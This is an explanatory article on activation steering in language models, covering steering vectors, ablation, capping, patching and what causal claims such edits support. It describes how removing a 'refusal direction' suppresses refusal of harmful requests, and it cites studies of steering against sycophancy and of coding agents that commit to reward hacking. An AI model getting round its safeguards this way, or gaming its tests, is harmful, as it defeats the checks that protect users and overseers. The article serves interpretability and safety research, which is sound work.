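# Activation steering in language models: what it proves about a model's internals and when it can serve as a safeguard

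## What is activation steering?

Activation steering changes what a language model does by editing the numbers it computes while it runs. A language model produces text one small piece at a time, and it computes each piece through a long series of intermediate results, called activations. To steer the model, a researcher shifts some of these activations in a chosen direction and lets the computation continue. The user's text and the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, stay the same.

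*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with the two more familiar ways of adapting a model. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training, and prompting changes the input. Steering changes neither, so a developer can restore the original model at any time by switching steering off.

In a simple early demonstration, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) subtracted a model's intermediate results for the word "Hate" from those for "Love". It then added the difference to the model's intermediate results as the model continued the sentence "I hate you because". This changed the continuation from an insult to "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

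### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. In GPT-2-XL, one of the models that Turner and colleagues steered, each vector holds 1,600 numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Every layer performs two computations: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token's vector separately. Neither computation replaces the vector. Each one adds its result to what is already there. If h₀ is the vector at the start and hₗ the vector after layer l, the update rule in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) is:

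hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + (attention result) + (feed-forward result)

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Each token has its own, and an activation is the value of that vector for one token at one layer. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The system uses those probabilities to pick the next token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

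Steering works because the residual stream is additive. A vector added at layer 13 remains part of the total at layer 14, and every later layer takes the edited total as its input. An edit at one position can also alter the computation at every later position, because attention at each token draws on the residual streams of that token and all the tokens before it. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes this dependence formally. If the edit changes an output token, it also changes the text from which the model continues.

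### Directions, projections and probes

A single number out of the 1,600 seldom has a clear meaning, so researchers look for directions, each of which combines many numbers in fixed proportions. A direction is a vector v of length one. The amount of that direction in an activation h is called the projection. It is the dot product of v and h, which is found by multiplying each number in v by the corresponding number in h and adding the products.

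p = v · h

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. If the direction is v = (⅔, ⅔, ⅓) and the activation is h = (5, 2, 4), the projection p is 10/3 + 4/3 + 4/3 = 6. A quite different activation could have the same projection, because p measures only position along v, and changes at right angles to v don't affect it.

Directions are of interest because of the linear representation hypothesis, the conjecture that models encode concepts such as sentiment, language or truthfulness as directions in activation space. Ostermann and colleagues base their argument for steering on a weaker claim, that approximately linear structure is common and stable enough for an edit to have predictable effects. The hypothesis therefore doesn't have to hold for every concept, layer and model.

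Researchers can use a direction to read activations without changing them. They do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to recover some property of the text from activations. The simplest probes project the activations onto a direction and compare the result with a threshold. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces a wave of probing studies between 2016 and 2019, which tested whether syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length could be recovered from a given layer. These studies found many kinds of information in activations, but finding information there does not show that the model uses it, just as a speedometer accurately shows a car's speed even though pushing the needle down would not slow the car.

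*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) treats an accurate reading as evidence of correlation only. For a causal claim, it requires an experiment that stimulates or suppresses the activity and compares the outcome with a baseline. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) also turns to causal methods to find out which properties a model uses, and adds that probing helps mainly when researchers already have a property in mind. Steering is one such causal method. It changes p, which a probe only computes, and then lets the model continue running.

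### From one pair of prompts to hundreds

The technique has roots outside language models. Turner and colleagues cite 2016 work in which researchers made an image generator's faces smile by shifting its internal vectors along one direction. Ostermann and colleagues describe a 2017 text model in which a single unit tracked sentiment, and fixing that unit's value pushed the output towards praise or complaint. In 2022 Subramani and colleagues extracted steering vectors from a language model with frozen weights, but they had to run a separate numerical optimisation for each one.

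Activation Addition, the method behind the "Love" and "Hate" example, removed that step in August 2023. It computes the vector by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another, and the researcher then picks a layer and a multiplier by trial. Two months later, Zou and colleagues named the wider area representation engineering and divided it into reading and control. They used many examples for each concept and usually extracted the direction with principal component analysis, which finds the axis along which a set of vectors varies most. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, December 2023) kept the plain subtraction of Activation Addition but averaged it over hundreds of pairs to reduce the noise from any single pair.

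Their recipe is the standard way to build a difference-in-means vector. It starts from a multiple-choice question in which one answer shows the behaviour and the other shows its opposite. One of their questions, for example, announces a plan to make the model speak in more slang and asks whether it consents. It belongs to a set about corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction from developers. The researchers write the question out twice, once with the letter of the "yes" answer at the end and once with the letter of the "no" answer. They run the model on both versions and record the activation at the answer letter, at one chosen layer. They subtract the activation for the answer without the behaviour from the activation for the answer with it, repeat this for all N questions, and average the results:

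difference in means = (1/N) × Σ [h(question, answer with the behaviour) − h(question, answer without it)]

The subtraction largely cancels what the two versions share, such as the topic and the wording. The answer letters differ within each pair, so they do not cancel there. They average out across pairs only if "A" marks the answer showing the behaviour about as often as "B" does, which is one reason to use many questions.

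In the three-number example, suppose the average activation is (4, 3, 4) with the behaviour and (2, 1, 3) without it. The difference is (2, 2, 1), which has length 3. Dividing the difference by its length gives the direction v = (⅔, ⅔, ⅓) from above. The projections of the two averages onto v are 6 and 3, so a projection of 6 looks typical of activations with the behaviour and 3 looks typical of those without it.

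Panickssery and colleagues steer by adding a multiple of the vector at every token after the user's prompt. They tested every layer with multipliers of 1 and −1 and kept the one with the largest effect, which was layer 13 in the smaller of their two Llama 2 chat models. They steered that model with a vector for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and asked it about a plan to eat only dessert. The model enthusiastically endorsed the plan with a multiplier of 2 and politely warned about sugar and fat with a multiplier of −2.

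The contrasting examples can come from transcripts as well as multiple-choice questions. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of a model writing code to study reward hacking, which means scoring well on a proxy such as a test suite while failing the intended task. Another model labelled sentence-length segments in which the coding model committed to a hack or declined one. For each class, the researchers took the activations on the labelled segments and subtracted the average activation over the rest of the same transcript, so that features of the particular task would tend to cancel. They then subtracted the "decline" direction from the "hack" direction.

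The choice of where to collect activations can greatly affect how well steering works. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, held the steering procedure fixed across three models and varied only the source of the activations. Steering succeeded 47.6 percent of the time on average when the activations came from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour, just before any answer, but only 19.8 percent when they were averaged over the tokens of an answer that already displayed it. Steering counted as successful if a judge model found both the target behaviour and readable text. The answers plainly contained the behaviour, so a place where a property is easy to detect can still be a poor place to find a vector that produces it.

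An optimised vector is trained rather than computed by subtraction. The researcher freezes the model's weights and adjusts the vector by gradient descent until adding it makes wanted continuations more likely and unwanted ones less likely. Meek and colleagues trained such vectors for their coding agent alongside the difference-in-means vector. Because training can settle on any vector that has the desired effect on the output, there is less reason to think the result corresponds to a recognisable concept.

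### Four ways to edit an activation

Once researchers have a direction, they usually use it to edit activations in one of four ways. In the formulas below, v has length one, p is the projection v · h before the edit, α is the steering strength, and τ is a threshold. The last column applies each edit to the activation (5, 2, 4), whose projection is 6.

| Edit | New activation | New projection | (5, 2, 4) becomes |
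|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, α = −3 | h + αv | p + α | (3, 0, 3) |
| Ablation | h − pv | 0 | (1, −2, 2) |
| Capping, τ = 3 | h − max(0, p − τ)v | the smaller of p and τ | (3, 0, 3) |
| Flooring, τ = 9 | h + max(0, τ − p)v | the larger of p and τ | (7, 4, 5) |

Addition moves the activation by a fixed amount, towards the behaviour if α is positive and away from it if α is negative. Ablation removes the activation's component along v, so the projection becomes zero. Zou and colleagues call this operation "projection" in their 2023 toolkit. Capping lowers the projection to τ if it is above τ, and flooring raises it to τ if it is below. Otherwise, both leave the activation unchanged.

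Addition and capping give the same answer in the table, which is a coincidence of the chosen numbers. The difference appears when the model processes more than one token. Suppose five tokens have projections of 6, 2, 1, 0 and −2, and a floor now sits at 0:

| Projection before | After addition (α = −3) | After ablation | After a cap at 3 | After a floor at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
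| 2 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | −5 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Addition moves all five tokens by 3, including four that showed little or none of the behaviour. The last token ends at −5, which may be lower than any value the model reaches without steering. Researchers call an activation off-manifold when it is unlike those the model produces on real inputs, and later layers may process such an activation in ways that have little to do with how they normally work. The cap changes one token and leaves the other four unchanged. Ablation makes large changes to tokens with large projections and small changes to the rest, but it also raises the last token from −2 to 0, because it removes the direction whether its amount is positive or negative.

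A cap only leaves most tokens alone if τ lies above most projections. Set at −4 in this example, it would move every token.

Authors differ over which way the direction points, so the terms need some care. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) introduced activation capping to hold chat models near their default assistant persona, and reported fewer harmful replies. Its direction points towards the wanted persona, and its formula raises any projection below τ up to τ, which the table calls a floor. Meek and colleagues point their direction towards hacking and lower projections that exceed τ, which is a cap. A floor at τ along v is the same edit as a cap at −τ along −v.

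Steering strengths are also hard to compare across papers. Panickssery and colleagues multiply the raw difference in means, so a multiplier of 1 shifts activations by the full average gap between the two kinds of example. In the three-number case, that is the same as α = 3 with a direction of length one. When Lu and colleagues steer by addition, they scale the shift to the average length of activations at the layer being steered. A coefficient of 2 may therefore change activations slightly in one experiment and greatly in another.

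Papers also differ in where they apply the edit. Activation Addition edits activations at positions in the prompt, contrastive activation addition edits them at every token after the prompt, and Meek and colleagues edit them at a single layer for each token of the model's generated reasoning. Lu and colleagues found that they had to edit several neighbouring layers at once to get a useful effect.

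### Activation patching

Activation patching is an analysis method closely related to steering. Researchers copy all or part of an activation from one run of the model into another. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates this with two prompts and three runs. In the first run, the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model answers "Paris", and the researcher saves the activations. In the second run, the prompt is "The Colosseum is in" and the model answers "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but the researcher replaces the activation at one layer and one token with the saved one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the copied activation carried enough information to change the answer in that context. The researcher repeats the test at other layers and tokens to map where that information is.

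The choice of the two prompts determines what the experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that an activation for the Colosseum prompt holds several facts: the text is in English, it concerns a landmark, and it makes a factual statement about a place. Copying from "The Louvre is in" isolates the landmark, because everything else matches, while copying from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt isolates the language. The direction of copying also matters, because copying an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into a run that lacks it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and the reverse tests whether it is necessary to maintain it.

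Patching and steering differ in where the new value comes from. Patching uses an activation that the model computed for a different input. In steering by addition, the researcher adds an average taken over many examples, at any strength, with no upper limit. Patching also needs a matching second prompt for each test, whereas one steering vector can serve for any input. This makes patching awkward for controlling a working system, because nobody has prepared a matching prompt for the user's next message.

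Patching along a single direction v has the same form as addition. The edit is h + (p′ − p)v, where p and p′ are the projections of the current and saved activations onto v, but the size of the change depends on the model's own value in the other run. With the activation (5, 2, 4) and a saved projection of 3, the result is again (3, 0, 3).

### Evidence and mitigation

Researchers first edited activations to study models, and many now propose controlling models the same way. Ostermann and colleagues argue that steering is a method for adapting models, like fine-tuning and prompting, and not only an interpretability tool. The arithmetic is the same in both uses, but a researcher who presents a steering experiment as evidence about a model has to show different things than a developer who proposes steering as a safeguard.

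A researcher who claims that a certain direction plays a causal part in sycophancy must show that adding the vector increases flattery and that the increase depends on this direction in particular. The second point requires a matched random control, in which a random vector of the same size is applied in the same way. To support a claim about how the model ordinarily works, the researcher should also show that the direction is active when the unedited model flatters users, and that removing it weakens the flattery. An intervention too disruptive for a commercial product can still be informative in the laboratory, provided the disruption does not itself account for the result.

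A developer who wants to use steering to suppress sycophancy in a working system has to show that it does so on the inputs the system will receive, without damaging the system's other abilities. The developer also needs a gate, a rule for deciding from the context or the activations whether to steer, though the rule can be to always steer. The strength and thresholds must be calibrated on data from the setting in which the system will operate, with evidence that they still work when that setting changes. Explaining the mechanism would help to predict failures, but the developer can meet these requirements without doing so. An optimised vector might pass every test even if nobody can interpret it. A well-established causal role also doesn't guarantee that a direction will be useful as a safeguard, because legitimate tasks may depend on the same direction.

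## What kind of causal claim can steering support?

Steering can support a causal claim because the researcher, rather than the prompt, sets the projection. In an ordinary run, the prompt affects both the activations and the answer, so the two can be correlated even if neither depends on the other. For example, a prompt about a casino might raise the projection onto some direction and, through a separate mechanism, raise the bet that the model recommends. The projection would then predict the bet, but changing the projection would not change the bet. If a researcher edits the projection and keeps the prompt and the weights fixed, a systematic change in the answer can only come from the edit.

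In 2021, Elazar and colleagues designed a test for probes based on this reasoning. According to *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), they used a linear probe to find the directions that carried a property, removed those directions, and measured how the model's performance changed. They found that a probe's accuracy need not match the property's importance to the task.

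In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied a similar test to the parts of a single probe. The probe measured truthfulness from the activations of Google's open model Gemma 2 9B while the model, instructed to deceive, judged factual statements "True" or "False". The researchers split the probe's direction into smaller features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned directions. Removing 16 features that strongly affected both the probe and the model's answer flipped 13 percent of answers, and removing 54 such features flipped 27 percent. Removing features that mainly affected the probe flipped only about 6 percent, although it shifted the probe's output almost five times as far. Removing random features flipped 1 percent.

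### Readout without control

Walsh and Barkett (2026) encountered the casino problem in practice in *Representation Without Control*. They studied the realization effect, a finding from behavioural economics that people tend to take more risk after a loss that exists only on paper and less after one they have settled by paying. Their prompts described a gain or loss as either open or settled, and some also asked for a bet between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk preference from 1 to 5.

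Walsh and Barkett recorded activations at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B for 756 pairs of prompts, one open and one settled in each pair, and used the difference between the two means as the direction. In tests on new prompts, the settled version had the higher projection onto this direction in 91.1 percent of 756 pairs, 80.6 percent of 324 pairs that asked about bets or investments, and 92.9 percent of 28 pairs written by a different language model.

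Differences between the prompts accounted for the link between the projection and behaviour. An increase of one standard deviation in the projection went with a bet 84 francs larger, but once the researchers controlled for the subject of the scenario, the amount of money and other features of the prompt, the difference shrank to 5 francs, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

They then steered the model by adding the direction at the last token, using the same 648 prompts at each strength. Positive strengths push towards "settled" and negative ones towards "open". About three quarters of the answers were usable, and the table compares each of these with the unsteered answer to the same prompt.

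| Steering strength | Mean change in bet (francs) | Mean change in risk preference | Median change in either |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | +11.80 | +0.094 | 0 |
| +50 | +7.24 | +0.013 | 0 |
| +75 | +8.21 | −0.025 | 0 |
| +100 | +15.24 | −0.050 | 0 |
| +150 | +12.80 | −0.080 | 0 |

If the direction controlled betting, steering forwards and backwards along it should have moved the bets in opposite ways. Instead, the average bet rose slightly in both cases, and the typical answer did not change.

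### What a null result leaves open

This null result is evidence against the specific claim that adding this vector at this layer and token substantially changes Gemma 3 4B's bets. Walsh and Barkett did not try other layers or steer at every token, and they reported no confidence intervals for the changes.

Walsh and Barkett's positive control was also weak. A positive control tests an edit on a task where it ought to work, so that a failure elsewhere is informative. They asked the model to label each scenario "realized" or "paper" and steered it with a slightly different version of the direction. The share of "realized" labels went from 14.0 percent without steering to 19.8 percent at +100 and 12.0 percent at −100, while accuracy stayed near chance. Some of the prompts also contained the instruction twice by mistake. The direction may have no part in betting, or the edit may have been too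 weak to have much effect on anything. Walsh and Barkett argue against the second explanation because even a weak edit should have produced opposite effects at opposite signs. That argument is not decisive, since noise could easily hide a very small reversal.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, give a more general account of why readable directions fail to steer. For a small edit, they show that the change in a concept's probability is approximately a product of three factors:

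change in probability ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

The steering vector is v, and J is the matrix that converts a small change in the activation into changes in the score of every token in the vocabulary. The vector r has a 1 for each token that expresses the concept and a 0 for all others. The standard deviation σ and the correlation are both calculated over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its current probability.

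Shafran and Geva call the factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment. Capacity is low when the later layers barely react to the edit. Responsiveness is low when the context gives the concept's tokens almost no probability, or almost all of it. Alignment is low when the later layers react by promoting unrelated tokens. In tests on four models and 50 concepts, low capacity cut the effect of steering by 84 percent and low responsiveness cut it by 95 percent. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so that steering with a concept's direction suppressed the concept.

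The factors depend on where the edit is made. In one example, Shafran and Geva gave a model "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and steered towards "green" at different tokens. The later layers were most sensitive at the final token, but alignment there was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the earlier word "green". By their estimate, steering at the earlier word had 3.2 times the effect on the answer. An experiment that steered only at the last token, as Walsh and Barkett's did, could therefore miss an influence that acts through earlier tokens.

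A null result for one direction is also weak evidence about other directions that carry the same information. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about places that do not exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a probe perfectly separated invented names from real ones. Adding the difference-in-means direction for the same distinction backfired, making the model refuse less and make up more answers. The researchers then built a second direction from the output weights for cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately". This direction lay nearly at right angles to the first but also separated the two groups almost perfectly. Adding it cut fabrication from about 70 percent to about 40 percent. For output format, by contrast, a single direction distinguished replies with unwanted code markers from clean ones,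 and adding it removed the markers from every reply.

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) reports a null result that supports a firmer conclusion. Liu studied medical exam questions that Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these failures from others with 71.6 percent accuracy, about 5 points better than always guessing the more common kind. Liu then tried 29 configurations of linear steering on 1,273 questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. In one main test, accuracy changed by −0.2 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.8 to +2.4. An equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is smaller than a margin chosen in advance, found that the change was within 2.5 points of zero. Steering for refusal worked with the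 same code, so the null result was not due to a broken implementation.

The edits still changed between 38 and 56 percent of answers in the three conditions that Liu examined more closely, but they did not improve accuracy overall. Removing the direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, whereas removing random directions made almost no difference on average. A small trained network that edited activations nonlinearly raised accuracy by 2.8 points. The null result therefore applies to correcting these errors with fixed linear edits, and does not show that the direction has no effect or that no edit could help.

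### Four claims of rising strength

Successful steering needs just as much care, because the same result can appear in support of very different claims.

| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Pushing along the direction changes the output | A comparison of edited and unedited runs |
| Specificity | This direction has the effect and comparable ones do not | The same edit with matched random controls and other relevant directions |
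| Natural use | The model's own variation along the direction carries the effect | Edits that swap the projection between values from real inputs |
| Meaning | The direction holds a variable that later computation uses by its meaning | Edits that change every answer that depends on the variable, each in the appropriate way |

Steering can support the modest claim that modifying a hidden state influences the model. *Dynamical Parameters* (2026), a study of forecasting models, limits the word "causal" to the effect of such a modification, and adds that this effect does not establish that the model naturally uses the steering direction.

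Showing that a steering effect is specific requires controls, which researchers do not always run. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) found directions for several categories of moral concern in the open model OLMo 2 7B. Removing one category's direction harmed text about that category more than text about the others, and adding it produced a graded response. However, the study had no random-direction control and presents these results only as preliminary support. The comparison between categories is still some evidence of specificity, since an edit that only damaged the model would probably not have affected the matching category most.

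A direction can pass both tests without playing any part in the model's normal behaviour. Tapping below the kneecap makes the leg kick and tapping the shin does not, but people don't use that reflex to kick a football. Showing that the model normally uses the direction requires evidence that ordinary variation in its activations along that direction helps produce the behaviour.

Claiming that a direction represents a concept goes further than claiming that it affects the output. Suppose a direction appears to represent the city where a story takes place. If later layers use it as the city, then changing it from Paris to Rome should also change the story's language, currency and river. A vector that only made the word "Rome" more likely could steer strongly, outperform every random control and still fail this test. The experiment of Tiwari and colleagues shows that an effect may not support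 the interpretation it suggests. Removing features shared with their truth probe changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, regardless of the facts, and did not make the answers more accurate.

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, sets out a similar series of standards. First, a probe must read a property from new examples of the kind it was trained on. It must then read the property correctly when researchers deliberately change the input, which catches a probe that has only learned to track a red mug because the mug was always the target. Finally, researchers shift the activation until the probe gives the value for the changed input, and measure how closely this edit reproduces the effect of actually changing the input. This last test is stricter than checking whether the output changed, because it specifies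 in advance how the output should change.

### Sufficiency, necessity and mediation

An edit can test whether a direction is sufficient or necessary for a behaviour. A direction is sufficient, in a given context, if pushing activations along it produces the behaviour on inputs that would not otherwise produce it. Researchers test this by addition or flooring. A direction is necessary if the behaviour disappears or weakens without it, which they test by ablation or capping. Patching can test either, depending on which run supplies the projection.

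Mediation concerns the route from input to output. A direction mediates a behaviour if a change in the input alters the projection, and this alteration in turn changes the behaviour. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, use a standard measure called the indirect effect, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Let x be an input that produces the behaviour, x* one that does not, and m a score for the behaviour. Applied to a projection p, the indirect effect is:

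indirect effect = m(x*, with p set to its value on x) − m(x*)

In an invented example, a model's refusal score is 9 on a harmful request and 1 on a harmless one, a total difference of 8. A researcher reruns the harmless request with the projection onto the direction set to its value from the harmful request. The score rises from 1 to 6, so the indirect effect is 5. The researcher then runs the harmful request with the projection from the harmless one, and the score is 3. Changing only the request therefore raises the score by 2. The remaining 1 point appears only when the request and the projection change together. The direction carries most of the effect, but not all of it.

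Ordinary steering rarely measures mediation, because the researcher chooses the size of the edit and may push the activation's projection onto the steering direction outside its normal range. Patching along that direction avoids this by copying the projection from another real run, although the copied value may still be unusual in combination with the rest of the activation.

Whether a steering vector is sufficient also depends on the context. When Shafran and Geva steered models at strengths that kept the text fluent, about 94.5 percent of the added probability went to tokens that already ranked in the top 2.5 percent by probability. The vector mostly promoted continuations that the context already supported, so "sufficient" here means in combination with the rest of the activation.

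Tests of necessity can produce both false negatives and false positives. If a model has two independent routes to the same behaviour, removing either one may change nothing, even though the model normally uses both. Removing a direction can also weaken a behaviour because the edit damages something more general. When removing the direction for reasoning failures led to a loss of 3.6 points, Liu could not determine whether the direction merely overlapped with computation needed for correct answers or was itself part of that computation.

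### What the refusal direction represents

Refusal is one of the most closely studied steerable behaviours. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Balcells Obeso and colleagues examined 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a direction by subtracting the mean activation on harmless requests from the mean activation on harmful ones. Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it suppressed their refusal of harmful ones.

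These two results are good evidence that the direction is sufficient and necessary for refusal on the prompts tested. A small reproduction by Leung (2026), *Does a single direction mediate refusal?*, adds evidence of specificity, because removing the direction from a model with 1.5 billion parameters lowered refusal but removing a random direction did not. Adding and removing a direction is not enough to show mediation in the strict sense, although the title of the 2024 paper claims mediation. Arditi and colleagues also looked at natural variation and found that text which got past one model's refusals lowered the projection onto the direction, but this alone is a correlation. They left open what the direction means.

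The direction could represent the judgement that a request is harmful, or the decision to refuse it. Harmful requests usually produce both, so simply comparing harmful and harmless requests cannot separate them. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore examined harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless requests that it refused. Activations at the last token of the user's request grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that follows the request, grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse.

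Zhao and colleagues took one direction from each position. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests, so the effect on refusal could not distinguish the two directions. The researchers therefore appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Judging a request harmful now meant giving an agreeable answer rather than one typical of refusals. Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness direction thus affected two different tasks as expected if it represents harmfulness, which is the kind of evidence needed to support a claim about a direction's meaning.

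Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, tracked the separation through the layers of three models, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They compared a recognition direction with an execution direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite ways. The similarity was about −0.9 in early layers and approached that of random vectors in deep layers. They conclude that the two signals start out entangled and later become independent.

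The geometry supports a separation between harm recognition and refusal more evenly across models than the steering results do. Wu and colleagues pushed along the recognition direction on 100 ambiguous prompts and counted how often each model took the harmful reading. Llama did so for 42 percent of prompts and refused in only about a tenth of those cases. Mistral and Qwen did so for 74 and 96 percent, and refused in more than nine-tenths of those cases. Recognition could therefore change without triggering refusal in Llama, but it usually triggered refusal in the other two models, which shows that later layers can causally connect two directions that are at right angles. *HARC* (2026) also reports separable directions for harmfulness and refusal, but it treats the separation as a weakness and proposes further training to tie the two together.

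Cheng and colleagues studied how a refusal vector takes effect inside a model. They treated each model as a network of connected attention and feed-forward blocks, ran it on the same text with and without steering, and estimated the indirect effect of every connection. In models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, 8 to 11 percent of the connections were enough to recover 85 percent of the steering effect, while the rest recovered almost none of it.

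One study compared refusal vectors from three methods in Gemma and Llama models: difference in means and two kinds of training. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but the sets of connections through which they acted overlapped by roughly 90 percent and were largely interchangeable. Random sets twice as large recovered less than a tenth of the effect. Researchers therefore cannot infer from two dissimilar vectors that a model has two separate mechanisms for refusal.

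Attention computes scores, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and values, which determine what information it takes from them. When Cheng and colleagues held all the scores at their unsteered levels, steering lost 8.83 percent of its effect on average, compared with 64 percent when they held the values fixed. The vector therefore worked mainly by changing the information that attention moved, and very little by changing which tokens that information came from. Some attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, converted the vector into signals for words such as "forbidden", even when the vector itself did not correspond to recognisable words.

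These measurements trace the effect of a vector that the researchers added. They do not establish that an ordinary refusal takes the same path, because both runs used the same text and differed only in the steering. In *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) measured which attention heads in unsteered models mediated the difference between contrasting prompts and responses, then steered at the strongest mediators. For refusal, sycophancy and writing style, this worked better than steering at heads chosen by probes. The heads that carry a behaviour in normal operation thus seem to be good places to steer it, which suggests that ordinary and steered refusal share at least some machinery.

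## Does the model compute from the edited activation?

The meaning of a direction is hard to test for behaviours such as refusal or sycophancy, because nobody can say exactly what the model should write next if one internal variable changed. In a game with fixed rules, a researcher can work out the expected output in advance.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, tested this with the board game Othello. They trained a small model on lists of moves, with no information about the board or the rules, and then trained a probe to recover the position of the discs from the model's activations. Next, they adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a different colour on one square. A different colour on that square changes which moves are legal, so a model that computes from an internal board should now predict the legal moves for the altered position.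 They concluded that the internal board could control the model's predictions, at least in some situations.

### A task with a known next step

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) applied the same reasoning to language models with 7 billion parameters. In its task, the model starts in one of eight states, reads a sequence of moves and reports the state it ends in. The rules come from two mathematical groups, the quaternion group, Q8, and the dihedral group, D8, which describes the symmetries of a square. A group is a set of elements with a rule for multiplying them. Both groups have eight elements, and in both the order of multiplication matters.

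The states in Q8 are 1, i, j, k and their negatives, and each move multiplies the current state on the left by i, j, −i or −j. Starting from 1, applying j and then i gives i × j = k, while applying i and then j gives j × i = −k. The letter depends only on which moves occurred, but the sign also depends on their order. Shih and colleagues call the letter the visible coordinate and the sign the hidden bit, which is 0 for plus and 1 for minus. Their prompts replace all these symbols with arbitrary letters so that the model writes each part of a state as a single token.

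Now suppose the model has reached k, and a researcher edits its activations so that it holds −k instead.

| Next move | Next state from k | Next state from −k |
|---|---|---|
| i | −j (hidden bit 1) | j (hidden bit 0) |
| j | i (hidden bit 0) | −i (hidden bit 1) |

If the edit has changed the state, the next hidden bit should be 0 after the move i and 1 after the move j. If the edit only made one answer more likely, the model would be right after one move and wrong after the other.

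### Editing one hidden bit

Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write out the state after every move before giving its final answer. They made the edit at layer 12, at the token where the written trace gives the current hidden bit. From separate examples, they calculated the mean activation μ for each state and then moved the activation from one mean towards the other:

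new activation = h + P[μ(edited state) − μ(original state)]

P keeps only the part of the difference that lies along 16 chosen directions. Each activation has 3,584 numbers, so this is a narrow edit. The edit didn't alter the text, and the trace still showed the original bit.

The next hidden bit matched the edited state in 80 percent of cases in Q8 and 91 percent in D8. Shih and colleagues call this proportion register agreement, and they call the edited part of the activation a register, the computing term for a small store that holds a value in use. Agreement was only about 2 percent for edits along 16 random directions or outside the chosen ones. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the model must have continued from the original state almost every time. In further tests, one direction was enough in Q8 and two were enough in D8.

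In the move-swap control, the researchers kept the edited state and changed the next move, using cases where the two moves required different hidden bits. The model gave the bit required by the actual move about 79 percent of the time in Q8 and 84 percent in D8, or gaps of 0.57 and 0.68 over the bit required by the other move. The edit therefore did not just favour a fixed answer.

The conflicting-continuation control tests whether the inserted activation already contains the answer. The researchers replaced the average with an activation from one real trace that had passed through the edited state. They chose traces whose next hidden bit differed from the one the current move required, so a model that reproduced the trace's old continuation would get the bit wrong. The model followed the current move in 80 percent of cases in Q8 and 90 percent in D8.

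The effect depended on training the model to write out its steps. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned another copy on the same moves and final answers but left out the intermediate states, and they also tested the original model. A probe could read the current hidden bit perfectly in both models, because the bit was itself a token in the text, but register agreement stayed at chance. The main result held in a second model, Mistral-7B, where agreement was 0.93 in Q8 and 0.94 in D8.

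In these tests the researchers supplied the correct trace up to the edit. When the Qwen model wrote its own trace, agreement on the next step was 0.90 in D8 but 0.66 in Q8, below the 0.70 threshold the researchers had set in advance. The final answers followed the edited state in 85 percent of cases in D8 and 72 percent in Q8.

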